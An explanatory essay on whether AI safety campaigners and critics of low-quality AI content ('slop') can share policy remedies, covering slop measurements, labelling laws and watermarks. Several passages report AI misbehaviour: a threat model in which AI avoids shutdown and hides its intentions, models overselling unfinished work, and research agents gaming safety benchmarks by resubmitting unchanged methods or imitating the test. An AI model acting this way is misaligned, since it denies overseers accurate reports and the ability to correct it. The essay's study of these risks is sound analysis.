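# Can AI safety and concerns about low-quality AI content share policy goals?

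## What are the two sets of concerns, and what does each ask for?

People and groups want to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) for different reasons. Safety campaigners are mainly concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. They fear that advanced AI could escape human control or kill everyone, and AI safety is the effort to prevent such extreme harm. Content and labour campaigners are mainly concerned with what people already do with AI. They object to spam and poor machine-made content filling websites, music services and social media, to companies training commercial systems on creative work without paying for it, and to employers looking for ways to do without staff.

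Some politicians now address both audiences at once. In spring 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of data centres, which house the hardware that AI runs on, until Congress passes broad AI legislation. According to *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, an article from that spring in the newsletter Understanding AI, Sanders spoke of the economy, privacy and emotional well-being alongside human survival. Whether one policy could serve all these goals depends on what each group is worried about and what would satisfy it.

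### What counts as AI slop

AI slop is low-quality text, images, audio or video made with AI, cheaply and in bulk, with little regard for the people who receive it. Merriam-Webster, which chose "slop" as its 2025 word of the year, defines it similarly, as "digital content of low quality" that people usually produce in quantity with AI (Fortune, 2025).

The dictionary definition leaves out the recipient, who matters a good deal. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reserved the word for material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison is enthusiastic about AI models and uses them for many purposes, but objects to publishing their output unread, as when Microsoft ran an AI-generated travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a tourist attraction.

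Slop overlaps with several older nuisances, and laws and platform rules treat them differently:

- **Spam** is a matter of purpose and method, whoever or whatever writes it. Google (2024) forbids publishers to create many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, and the ban applies equally to pages that people typed by hand. A human content farm can therefore produce spam without producing any AI slop.
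- **Deepfakes** deceive by resemblance. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the European Union's legal definition: AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A forger may spend weeks on a single deepfake, which makes it the opposite of slop in everything except the tool.
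- **Disinformation** is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive or for economic or political gain. The European Commission separates it from misinformation, which people share without harmful intent. Neither needs AI, and slop can be perfectly true. An invented celebrity death that a content farm posts for advertising money is both slop and disinformation.

The definition of slop is hard to apply to content that is polished or accurate but that nobody reviewed. Suppose a company has a model write a guide to mortgages and posts it without anyone reading it. The grammar is faultless and the layout is attractive, but the guide is slop on Willison's test because nobody reviewed it. The polish would not count for much in *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) either. The paper lists "superficial competence" as one mark of typical slop, meaning a surface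 that would have taken skill to produce by hand, with little substance underneath. The other marks are that the maker spends far less effort than the work would otherwise need, and that the product suits mass production. But if the guide happens to be accurate and useful, it is not low-quality, and calling it slop seems wrong, however careless the company was. Readers, though, cannot tell whether it is accurate without doing the checking that the company skipped.

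European law avoids this problem by basing its rule on how the text was checked, not on its quality. Under the AI Act, a business or public body that publishes AI-generated text to inform people on matters of public interest must label it, unless a competent person has examined the substance or a responsible editor has had real control over it. The European Commission says that running a spell-checker does not count. An unchecked AI-generated article on public health therefore needs a label even if it is entirely accurate.

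The other hard case is a picture that an illustrator spends weeks assembling from AI-generated images, discarding most of them and painting over the rest. It takes a lot of work and is not made in bulk, and its maker plainly cares about whoever looks at it, so it is not slop on any of the definitions above. Some people will still call it slop. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums. Most complaints concerned visible faults, such as fused limbs and incoherent plots, or cruel and disturbing scenes. A smaller number rejected content simply because a machine had made it. One poster approved of the message in an AI image about accepting transgender children but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Creators who mix AI output with their own work objected, and one asked why this tool alone should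 disqualify a work.

If the complaint in that dispute is about quality, the illustrator can address it by making the artwork carefully. But care would not address the complaint that the model learned from other artists' pictures without permission, and neither would any policy aimed at slop.

Trained readers have trouble agreeing on what slop is, even when they work from the same guide. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors judge the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of editors scored between −0.12 and 0.11 on whether a whole text was slop. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much more common than the other, as it was here, but a measure that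 corrects for this still reached only 0.21 at best. The editors agreed much more on which passages were bad, with 64 to 80 percent of highlighted passages overlapping, depending on the pair. They could find the faults but differed over how many make a text slop. Some of the articles were by human writers, whose prose can also read as slop. A legal ban on slop as such would therefore depend on a judgement about which professional editors disagree.

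Slop also has defenders. Kommers and colleagues argue that it meets a real demand for content too specialised for anyone to make by hand. They compare slop with kitsch, which critics despised in the 1930s and museums now collect. Li and Banks found online posters who enjoyed slop, sometimes guiltily. Some of the public would therefore miss it, though that doesn't make it harmless.

### How much of it there is

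The best-documented surge in AI content is in music. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), an October announcement from the music-streaming company, the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, that is more than half of all uploads. Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent, usually to collect royalties for plays that no listener chose. If that fraud rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be under half a percent of all streams.

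Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI music's low share of listening to the company's practice of detecting these tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. The share might be quite different on a service that recommended them freely, so it doesn't show that nobody wants AI music. Listeners are also poor judges of their own exposure: Deezer (2026) reported in November that 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while its internal data showed that 57 percent of people did have some. Deezer sells its detection technology, so it has some interest in the problem looking large. "Fully AI-generated" also describes how a track was made rather than how good it is, and a few of the 90,000 may be good.

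The most careful estimate for text, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. The researchers ran AI-text detectors over a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the public web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They corrected for false alarms using pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, and for misses using test collections of known origin.

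That figure counts all AI text, so a dog-walking service that asks a chatbot to tidy its home page counts the same as a farm of fake recipe sites. Since text slop is AI text by definition, the figure is a rough upper limit on the amount of slop, and probably well above the true amount. Readers also don't encounter AI text evenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-connected part of the web, which includes small businesses and personal sites, but on 11.6 percent of pages at the few hundred most central domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The share was lower still on government sites, at about 6 percent.

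Estimates for video are larger and less precise. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up counts from providers and estimates that about 6.2 billion AI videos are generated a year, about 3.8 billion of them by a single service, Grok Imagine. It doesn't measure how many are published or watched. There is little evidence about what people see beyond Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which puts the share of AI videos shown to a new TikTok account at 59 percent. Kapwing makes video tools and used one test account, so the number deserves little weight.

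### The argument for existential risk

Safety campaigners worry about a different stage of the business. A company first trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting it until it performs well. The company or its customers then deploy the model, which means putting it to use. Both stages consume compute, the computing power that engineers often count in arithmetic operations. Safety campaigners are thinking of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whereas a slop farm can use a much cheaper model. The campaigners are also thinking of superintelligence, which may come later and would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work.

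The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) presents the basic argument as a few premises in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The premises and their supporting reasoning are roughly as follows.

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the mental skills needed to take over the world. Evolution produced the human brain by crude trial and error, and it would be strange if that search had found the best design there is.
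2. Such a machine could arrive fairly soon.
3. Unless its makers align it, that is, succeed in giving it goals that fit human values, it may end up with very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.
4. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act openly. People might then get no second chance.

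The third step meets the most resistance. A common objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to recognise that killing people is wrong. Häggström answers that this confuses facts with values. Intelligence helps a system find out what is true and how to achieve its goals, but a system built to maximise paperclip output could understand human morality perfectly well without being guided by it. Another objection is that a model confined to a computer cannot do much damage without robots, but it could persuade, deceive or pay people to act for it. Häggström concedes that the claim about dangerous goals is "not literally proven", which seems right. If its premises hold, the argument shows that a catastrophe is a serious possibility, but not how probable it is.

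Critics often reject the idea of existential risk from AI altogether. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, called it a "ghost story". AI ethics, a field neighbouring AI safety, deals with harms from present systems, such as bias, deepfakes, breaches of privacy and the use of other people's intellectual property. Many complaints about slop and unpaid training data fall under AI ethics, though plenty of people who make them have never heard of either field.

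The main change by 2026 is in the second step. In 2024, Häggström could still write that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was smarter than a human author in some respects and less smart in others. He singled out skill at AI research as decisive, because a system that is good at it can help build its successor, and progress might then speed up a great deal. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. To people who already accepted the rest of the argument, what had been forecast for some future decade now seems to be underway. Someone who rejects the third step can accept all of this and remain unworried, since skill at research is no evidence of hostile goals. But it is harder than it was two years ago to dismiss the argument on the grounds that AI is too weak.

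Häggström also reported that nobody had produced a convincing plan for alignment, and that many in the field had concluded that research alone would not be enough. Campaigners therefore turned to asking companies to stop. On 21 March 2026 about 200 people marched in San Francisco under the banner "Stop the AI Race", which Understanding AI describes as the largest AI safety protest in US history. They wanted each company to pause if the others did the same. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, chose that request because he thought employees and executives at the AI companies could support it. Other safety campaigners prefer to work more quietly on technical research and persuading officials, and ask for compulsory testing of frontier models before deployment. The most demanding campaigners want a ban on superintelligence.

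### Jobs, and the differences among content and labour campaigners

The labour concern is that employers will use AI to replace workers, or to make the remaining jobs worse paid and more closely watched. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labour, told Understanding AI that many people in the labour movement see AI more as the latest form of automation and surveillance than as something new. The evidence on job losses is mixed so far, but unions have already acted. Hollywood's actors and writers both struck in 2023, partly over AI. The actors won the right to control digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them. The writers won terms that stop studios from replacing them with generative AI or making them rewrite AI-generated scripts, which would pay less than original work. Writers may still use AI themselves if the company agrees.

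That last provision shows that the writers' union wanted a say over how AI enters the workplace and did not need to keep it out entirely. Outside such contracts, labour's aims are less settled. Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union body, would have a clear answer if asked what AI policy it wanted.

Platform users, by contrast, want to know which content is AI-generated and to be able to avoid it. About 80 percent of people in Deezer's latest survey wanted labels on AI music. Li and Banks describe posters who clicked "not interested" hundreds of times, or wiped a decade of viewing history, and still found the same videos in their feeds. Deezer has promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that hides fully AI-generated tracks from search results. A working switch would give listeners most of what they want, but it would do nothing for songwriters whose catalogues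 helped train the music generator.

Artists mainly want to decide whether AI companies may train on their work, to be paid if they agree, and to stop others from copying their voices and faces. A study for CISAC, the international federation of authors' societies, estimated that nearly a quarter of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. But Deezer, which cites the figure, took part in the study along with other companies in the industry.

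Publishers of news and books also demand payment, because they own rights in much of the text that AI companies want. They are less reliable allies against AI content, since some of them produce it. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025. It found signs of AI use in about 9 percent of the articles, mostly in small local papers. The European labelling rule exempts text under editorial control, so it requires little of a newspaper that edits what it prints.

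These are the main demands, by group:

| Group | Main complaint | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Platform users | AI content they did not want or did not recognise | Labels, filters and an off switch |
| Artists and performers | Unpaid use of their work; copies of their voice or face | Consent and payment for training data; control over digital replicas |
| Publishers | Unpaid use of articles and books | Consent and payment for training data, usually through licences |
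| Unions | Replacement, lower pay and surveillance at work | Job protections, mostly through contracts |
| Safety campaigners who favour regulation | Companies may deploy a dangerous model without knowing it | Compulsory testing of frontier models |
| Safety campaigners who want development to stop | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence | A pause in frontier development, or a ban on superintelligence |

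## Does a common cause mean a common remedy?

Listeners want to be able to turn off AI-generated music, songwriters want to be paid, and safety campaigners want a pause in AI development or compulsory tests. No single law would obviously meet all these demands. People who still favour a joint campaign usually argue that a few unaccountable companies cause both the harm from low-quality content and the harm from unsafe AI, so anything that restrains those companies should reduce both.

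### The common-cause argument

*We are fighting a shared battle* (Futerman, 2023) made the case at length to an audience mostly worried about existential risk. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. People decide whether AI does harm. If companies stopped developing new systems and everyone stopped deploying the existing ones, both kinds of harm would stop.
2. A handful of companies make the important decisions, and nobody outside them has much power to object.
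3. This is true however capable the technology is. Suppose present models are only "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them. Then talk of superintelligence gives the companies an excuse to ignore the damage they already do. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are gambling with everyone's lives.
4. Measures that slow these companies down or weaken them therefore reduce both kinds of harm.

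The measures Futerman had in mind included limits on compute, competition law, copyright lawsuits and legal liability for harmful output.

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, gave a more populist version in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. McCoy described jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres as the "symptoms", and the disease as a set of unaccountable billionaire investors and executives who are gathering enormous power in their companies. On this view, safety campaigners have been trying to treat the same disease all along.

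Some evidence suggests a shared cause. Futerman pointed out that Google had sacked prominent members of its AI ethics team for speaking out, and that half of OpenAI's safety team had left over what they saw as a lax approach to safety. The ethics and safety critics had lost the same argument inside the industry. Some slop also comes directly from frontier developers. Grok Imagine, which may generate more than half of all AI video, belongs to a company that trains frontier models.

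But slop also needs somebody to run the content farm, an advertising network to pay for the views, and a platform to carry the content. Many farms could use a model they have already downloaded, and no rule imposed on its maker would get that copy back. The second premise therefore fits existential risk better than it fits slop.

Even for existential risk, the companies may not be the only cause. Keller Scholl replied to Futerman that the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a core national interest. Scholl added that campaigners had held back other technologies for decades, but not ones that two superpowers urgently wanted while tensions between them were rising. Futerman answered that armies might gain as much from narrow systems as from general-purpose models, and that neither government would want private companies to become powerful enough to challenge it. If Scholl is right,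 weakening OpenAI would leave much of the pressure to develop AI in place.

David Mathers attacked the third premise. If superintelligence is not a serious prospect, the expected harm from AI is much smaller, and the benefits may well outweigh it. Wind farms harm wildlife, but that does not make them bad overall. Futerman replied that the essay was for people who already think the current path too risky, whatever their reason. This defends the argument only for a narrower audience, which excludes many people who are sick of slop but may like AI well enough when they have asked for it.

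Mathers also observed that the kind of danger affects the choice of remedy. Someone who fears that an unreliable chatbot will end up in charge of nuclear weapons can ask for a ban on exactly that. The ban would do little to reassure someone who fears superintelligence, which would be dangerous whatever its makers designed it for. Futerman's answer did not really address this point, which matters more here than the size of the harm.

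The argument is weakest at its fourth premise. Two problems with a common cause share a remedy only if the remedy acts on that cause. A negligent landlord may be to blame for both the damp and the faulty wiring in a building, and a better landlord would fix both, but a dehumidifier does nothing for the wiring. Many of the demands of content and labour campaigners similarly treat one problem without acting on the shared cause. For example, labelling an AI song lets listeners know what they are hearing but leaves the company that made the generator as powerful as before.

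### Is AI dangerous because it is poor or because it is capable?

The two groups also seem to disagree about what is wrong with AI. Critics of slop complain that AI writes and draws badly and gets facts wrong, while safety campaigners fear that it will become too capable at nearly everything. A warning about superintelligence can sound like advertising for AI companies to someone who mainly sees AI produce fake recipes and pictures of people with fused limbs.

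Slop has not died out as models have improved, which suggests that weak models are not its cause. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 longstanding open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, called that release "industrial pollution". They hold that a proof becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of dense manuscripts arriving at once will overwhelm the few people able to do so. This is harsh on a correct solution to an old problem, which is worth having even before many people understand it, and few would call it slop. But they are right that a better model does not give people more time to read what it produces.

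Willison (2026) quotes a social-media user's definition of slop as "something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". The definition is too broad, since it would cover a brilliant proof that a model found in an hour and an expert needs a month to follow. But it helps to explain why slop has persisted as models have improved, because it identifies the cause as a change in the effort involved. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), AI has made research papers much easier to produce without making them comparably easier to verify.

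Suppose the reviewers in a field have 100 hours a month and receive 20 papers, so each paper gets five hours. If authors submit ten times as many papers, each gets half an hour. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) gives the general rule that when researchers produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays fixed, the checking available for each one falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was.

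Readers also lose presentation as a rough guide to quality. Good presentation once took authors time, so a reviewer who was slightly too impressed by it did little damage. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the same habit can turn a useful journal into a harmful one once every author can polish a paper with almost no effort.

More capable models could worsen the flood of AI-generated content. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warned mathematicians about a possible successor to the businesses that sell fake research papers to scientists. One AI system would pick out important-looking questions in bulk and another would try to answer them. Even a small success rate would yield a steady supply of papers, and those papers might be correct.

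However, more capable AI can also make checking easier. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models how readers respond as writing and checking get easier at different rates. If only writing gets easier, readers ignore unknown authors and take famous ones on trust, so hardly anyone's work is properly checked. In the paper's example where the effort of checking falls twice as fast as that of writing, readers are verifying every paper by the time writing takes half as much effort as it did and checking takes a quarter.

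Mathematics shows some signs of this happier outcome. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger compared the results of searches for counterexamples in papers from the preprint server arXiv. About 6 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026 had an error that would require reworking a central claim. Of 137 papers from August and September, two did, or 1.5 percent. Colleagues had told Gehrunger that they now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. The later sample is small and covers only two months, so the improvement may be partly luck, but it is what one would expect if authors had begun to check their work with AI.

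Mathematicians have a reason to use the checker because mistakes can damage their reputations. A content farm that earns a fraction of a cent per view loses almost nothing when a recipe is wrong, so its operator has no reason to have a model check every page, even though it could. Better models will probably reduce errors where someone is held responsible for them, but elsewhere they will mostly make slop look more polished.

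It is consistent to believe both that AI fills the internet with rubbish and that it may become powerful enough to kill everyone. The rubbish exists because it is cheap to produce and there is little incentive to check it, and a model that writes a fake obituary can also write a proof. The remedies for the two problems are harder to reconcile than the diagnoses. People who object only to AI's mistakes should welcome more capable models, but safety campaigners want companies to stop building them.

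### Slop in safety research

The two concerns overlap inside AI companies. Developers hope that AI will do a growing share of alignment research, and if that research is slop, the consequences could be much worse than those of ordinary low-quality content. The safety researcher Abram Demski made this argument in the essay *Anti-Slop Interventions?* in February 2025. Demski had tried to use models for mathematical research and kept getting proofs that looked plausible but assumed their own conclusions. The flaw took longer to find with each new model, and Demski worried that AI was becoming convincing faster than it was becoming correct.

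The mathematical example is out of date, since models now prove hard theorems and a computer can check the proofs. A safety plan cannot be checked that way. Demski borrowed a scenario from John Wentworth, another safety researcher, in which a company asks an early but useful AI how to control a superintelligence. The AI returns a plan that looks sound. Nobody can test the plan on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life, so the company adopts it untested, lets its systems keep improving themselves, and discovers too late that the plan does not work. This could happen even if the AI did not deliberately deceive anyone.

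Demski concluded that safety researchers should help make models reason more consistently, and should publish their methods even if doing so speeds up AI progress. Demski illustrated this with an imagined technique that gets a model to apply what it knows in one context to all others. In this scenario, if the inventors keep the technique secret, a model persuades the industry two years later to adopt safety measures that don't work, and humanity dies out. If they publish it, AI progress is faster, but the model assesses its own safety proposals realistically.

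Several readers were unconvinced. One argued that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well, so fixing the slop would mean building dangerous AI sooner. The same reader asked why such an AI's ideas for improving itself wouldn't also be slop. Demski answered that researchers can quickly test the immediate effects of such an idea and discard it if it fails, but that its long-term effects are harder to check. This reader also held that aligning a superintelligence is harder than building one, and that somebody would probably build one first, whether the AI offered convincing but nonsensical safety plans or admitted it didn't know. Another reader thought that time was too valuable to give up, and that companies determined to race ahead would find reasons for confidence without a chatbot's help. Demski accepted that the research would very probably make AI more capable, and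 that the case for it weakens if companies would ignore an AI that admitted it didn't know.

Some of the argument was about how much the work would speed up useful safety abilities compared with dangerous ones. One commenter, trying to make the best case for Demski's view, imagined work that brings the useful abilities forward by three days for each day it brings the dangerous ones forward. The first critic thought the ratio was one to one. Neither had a measurement, and Demski thought that putting safety and capability on a single scale was too simple.

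*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar asymmetry between research that makes AI more capable and research on alignment, and attributes it to how each gets feedback. A developer who wants a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark and try again. Nobody can safely put a possibly hostile AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so alignment researchers rely on indirect evidence. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe may be worth little more than one if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, because an error in that theory could undermine them all. Training also rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

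Ryan Greenblatt described similar behaviour from everyday use in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In Greenblatt's experience, models from late 2025 and early 2026 oversold unfinished work and got better at seeming useful faster than at being useful, especially on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that these particular faults would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on questions where even experts disagree. Research that makes AI more powerful is less exposed to these faults. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt called AI development "pretty verifiable" and gave this as one reason models are so good at it.

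Safety research can also go well when the target is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct known faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reliably raised scores on several safety benchmarks with little loss of general ability. Some also broke the rules, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, or by building training data that imitated the test.

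Sloppy AI therefore probably does more damage to safety research than to the research that makes AI powerful. It is still uncertain whether fixing the sloppiness would make anyone safer. Either way, there is little overlap on which to build a joint campaign. Labels and filters on people's feeds would not catch a flawed safety plan, because it never appears there. Demski's proposed remedy is a better model, which an illustrator losing work to AI has no reason to want.

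### Barnett's objection

Some safety campaigners would accept all this and still back restrictions that others want for different reasons, because any delay gives researchers more time. Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, argued against this. Digital artists had just staged a mass protest on the portfolio site ArtStation against AI art, and a few opponents of AI were reportedly planning to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Barnett called such opponents "neo-luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

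Barnett's main point was that AI progress depends on compute, data and better algorithms, so if a law blocks one of these, work on the others continues. The law may therefore change what kind of AI is built as well as delay it, and some kinds may be easier to align than others. A restriction designed to protect artists' incomes would slow the dangerous part of AI development only by coincidence. It might also hamper alignment, for example if copyright law kept useful training data from safety researchers, or create an overhang, meaning unused potential that allows rapid progress once the restriction ends.

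Barnett also worried about lock-in. Once a legislature has built one regulatory system, switching to another can be very hard, so passing a poor law now may make it harder to pass a good one later. Barnett expected better opportunities later, because it is natural to care about human extinction and people would care about it more as AI advanced.

Barnett made an exception for the case in which very powerful AI was less than five years away. Barnett thought that helping vaguely friendly groups to pass badly designed rules would then be "desperate, but sensible". The essay appeared in December 2022, so the five years end in December 2027. Anyone who now expects very powerful AI within a year or two can accept everything else that Barnett wrote and still conclude that helping these groups is sensible.

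Several people replied that the essay underrated crude restrictions. The commenter scasper argued that almost any rule which makes risky AI harder to develop or less profitable will slow it down. Strict copyright rules for image generators, for example, would cut the revenue of companies that also build riskier systems, and would set a precedent that courts could apply to other models. scasper thought the important question was how much a rule harms alignment research compared with the rest of the field. Lauro Langosco agreed that safety campaigners shouldn't adopt other groups' proposals wholesale, but thought a successful alliance would look for shared interests and push specifically for those.

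A reader who had organised climate protests gave a different reply, arguing that opposition to AI would keep growing whatever safety campaigners did, and that if its leaders were as unreasonable as Barnett feared, they would force bad policies through anyway. The reader thought campaigners would do better to approach these leaders early with a decent proposal, explain how it solves their problem and see who agrees. If half of them refused, campaigners could work with the other half. McCoy made much the same point to Transformer in 2026, saying that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law.

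This is a good reason to join the talks, but not to support every proposal made there, and Barnett's objection still applies to each one. Perhaps the most useful comment came from Jsevillamol, who considered the artists' likely demands one at a time and was mildly in favour of labels on AI content but undecided about the rest.

### Four questions to ask of any restriction

The dispute suggests four tests for judging a restriction on its own terms, whoever proposed it.

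1. **What does it limit?** Barnett's inputs are part of the answer, but a rule can also act on deployment, publication or a company's income.
2. **Do both harms pass through that point?** It is not enough that the same company is to blame for both. The particular thing that the rule restricts has to be something that both harms need.
3. **Can the activity move or find a substitute?** A content farm can change platforms, and a developer can change countries or get more out of the same hardware.
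4. **Once the demand is met, does one side lose its reason to continue?** One reader told Barnett that visual artists were asking for consent or payment, and not for a ban on training with their work. A company that can afford to pay them could end the campaign with a cheque and carry on building.

A cap on uploads per account is one of the simplest rules against slop. arXiv recently decided to cap individual submissions because AI was increasing the supply of low-quality papers, as Jones reported in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (2026). Such a cap limits publication but not the training or use of models. It restricts bulk slop because a content farm earns nothing from a song it cannot post. But it would not address existential risk, because a company can train a dangerous model without uploading anything.

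The cap also works only if the platform can check who owns each account. Deezer receives about 2.7 million AI tracks in a 30-day month, so with a limit of ten tracks per account each month, the uploaders would need 270,000 accounts. Requiring a passport for each account would make that hard, but the limit is hardly an obstacle if a program can open accounts for free. arXiv can ask new authors to find an established researcher to endorse them, but *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* points out that this also keeps out independent scholars and newcomers to a field. If the cap does work, platform users will have little reason to campaign over what happens inside AI companies, because their own feeds will already be clean.

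A cap on training compute would prohibit anyone from using more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train one model. This would limit frontier models for as long as greater ability requires more compute. It would do little to reduce slop, because content farms can already produce it with existing models, and new models below the cap will do it better. Workers might gain a little if the cap delayed systems able to replace them, but their employers would keep the tools they already have.

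A compute cap is also vulnerable to substitution. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, after three years a developer could stay within the cap and build a model that would once have needed eight times the limit. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the cap. Developers could also move to a country without one, and if Scholl is right about national interest, some governments would welcome them. Safety campaigners would therefore have good reason to continue after winning a cap, to defend it and tighten it each year. Platform users would have gained almost nothing from the original cap, so they would probably have little reason to join these later campaigns.

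## Do labels and platform rules for AI content also reduce extreme risks?

Labels are among the demands that content campaigners have come closest to winning. The European Union, China and California have passed laws on marking AI content, and about 30 US states have rules for political advertising. These laws rely on provenance marks, which are labels, watermarks or signed records showing how content was made.

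### How the marks work and how they fail

A visible label is text or a symbol that identifies content as AI-generated. Anyone can crop it out, and the content's creator can comply with a labeling rule while making the label hard to see. The Express Tribune (2026) described a realistic deepfake advertisement from the US midterm campaign with "AI-generated" in easily missed type in the bottom corner.

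A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for text. Before the model writes each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the model more likely to choose a green word. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

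Suppose the lists are equally long and a text has 200 words. A human author who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words, give or take about seven. The chance of a human text having 140 or more is less than one in 100 million. But if another model rephrases the text and the count drops to 120, about one human text in 350 would score as high. A university that treated 120 as proof would wrongly accuse about 100 students for every 35,000 honest essays.

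This kind of watermark also depends on the software that picks the words. Developers of open models publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can download them and run the model with software that adds no watermark.

To create a signed provenance record, a camera or editing program attaches a note to the file describing its origin and edits, then signs the note digitally. If someone later alters the picture or the note, the signature no longer matches. But the whole record is easy to remove, and taking a screenshot usually removes it by accident, so a missing record proves very little. A valid record shows who signed the file, but the picture can still mislead, since someone could use a trustworthy camera to photograph a fake on a screen.

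Detectors don't require the maker's cooperation. Developers train them on examples of human and AI work to estimate which kind a new item resembles. Their mistakes can affect some people much more than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61 percent of them as AI-generated. Newer detectors are better, and Visokay and colleagues corrected for false alarms when estimating how much of the web is AI text. That correction works for averages, but a teacher can't use it to determine whether a particular student was wrongly flagged.

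Visible labels, watermarks and signed records need some cooperation from whoever makes or handles the content, so they are most useful for sorting the work of people who don't mind being identified.

### What the laws require

According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on its output. It also requires those who use these systems to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest to their audience.

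Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained. Content circulating before August needs no mark, according to Cobalt (2026), another law firm. The full rule has therefore applied only since December, which is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

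Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that the European Commission announced in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Those that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the trade site emailexpert.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and place more of the burden on platforms. AI services must add a visible label where the content could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If they find none, they must label the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader admits using AI, and as suspected when they only detect traces of AI. This grading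 is a sensible response to false accusations because the audience can see how strong the evidence is. Users can also ask for output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made a piece of content. The act doesn't cover text, so it does nothing about fake recipe sites. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026 and added two rules that take effect in January 2027. Large platforms must show users any provenance data they find, and websites that host models for download must not knowingly offer one that omits the required marks.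 The second rule is meant to address open models, but it cannot affect existing copies or websites outside California's control.

### What platforms do about slop

Labeling AI content still leaves audiences to filter it themselves. Platforms can do more by changing what they recommend and pay for.

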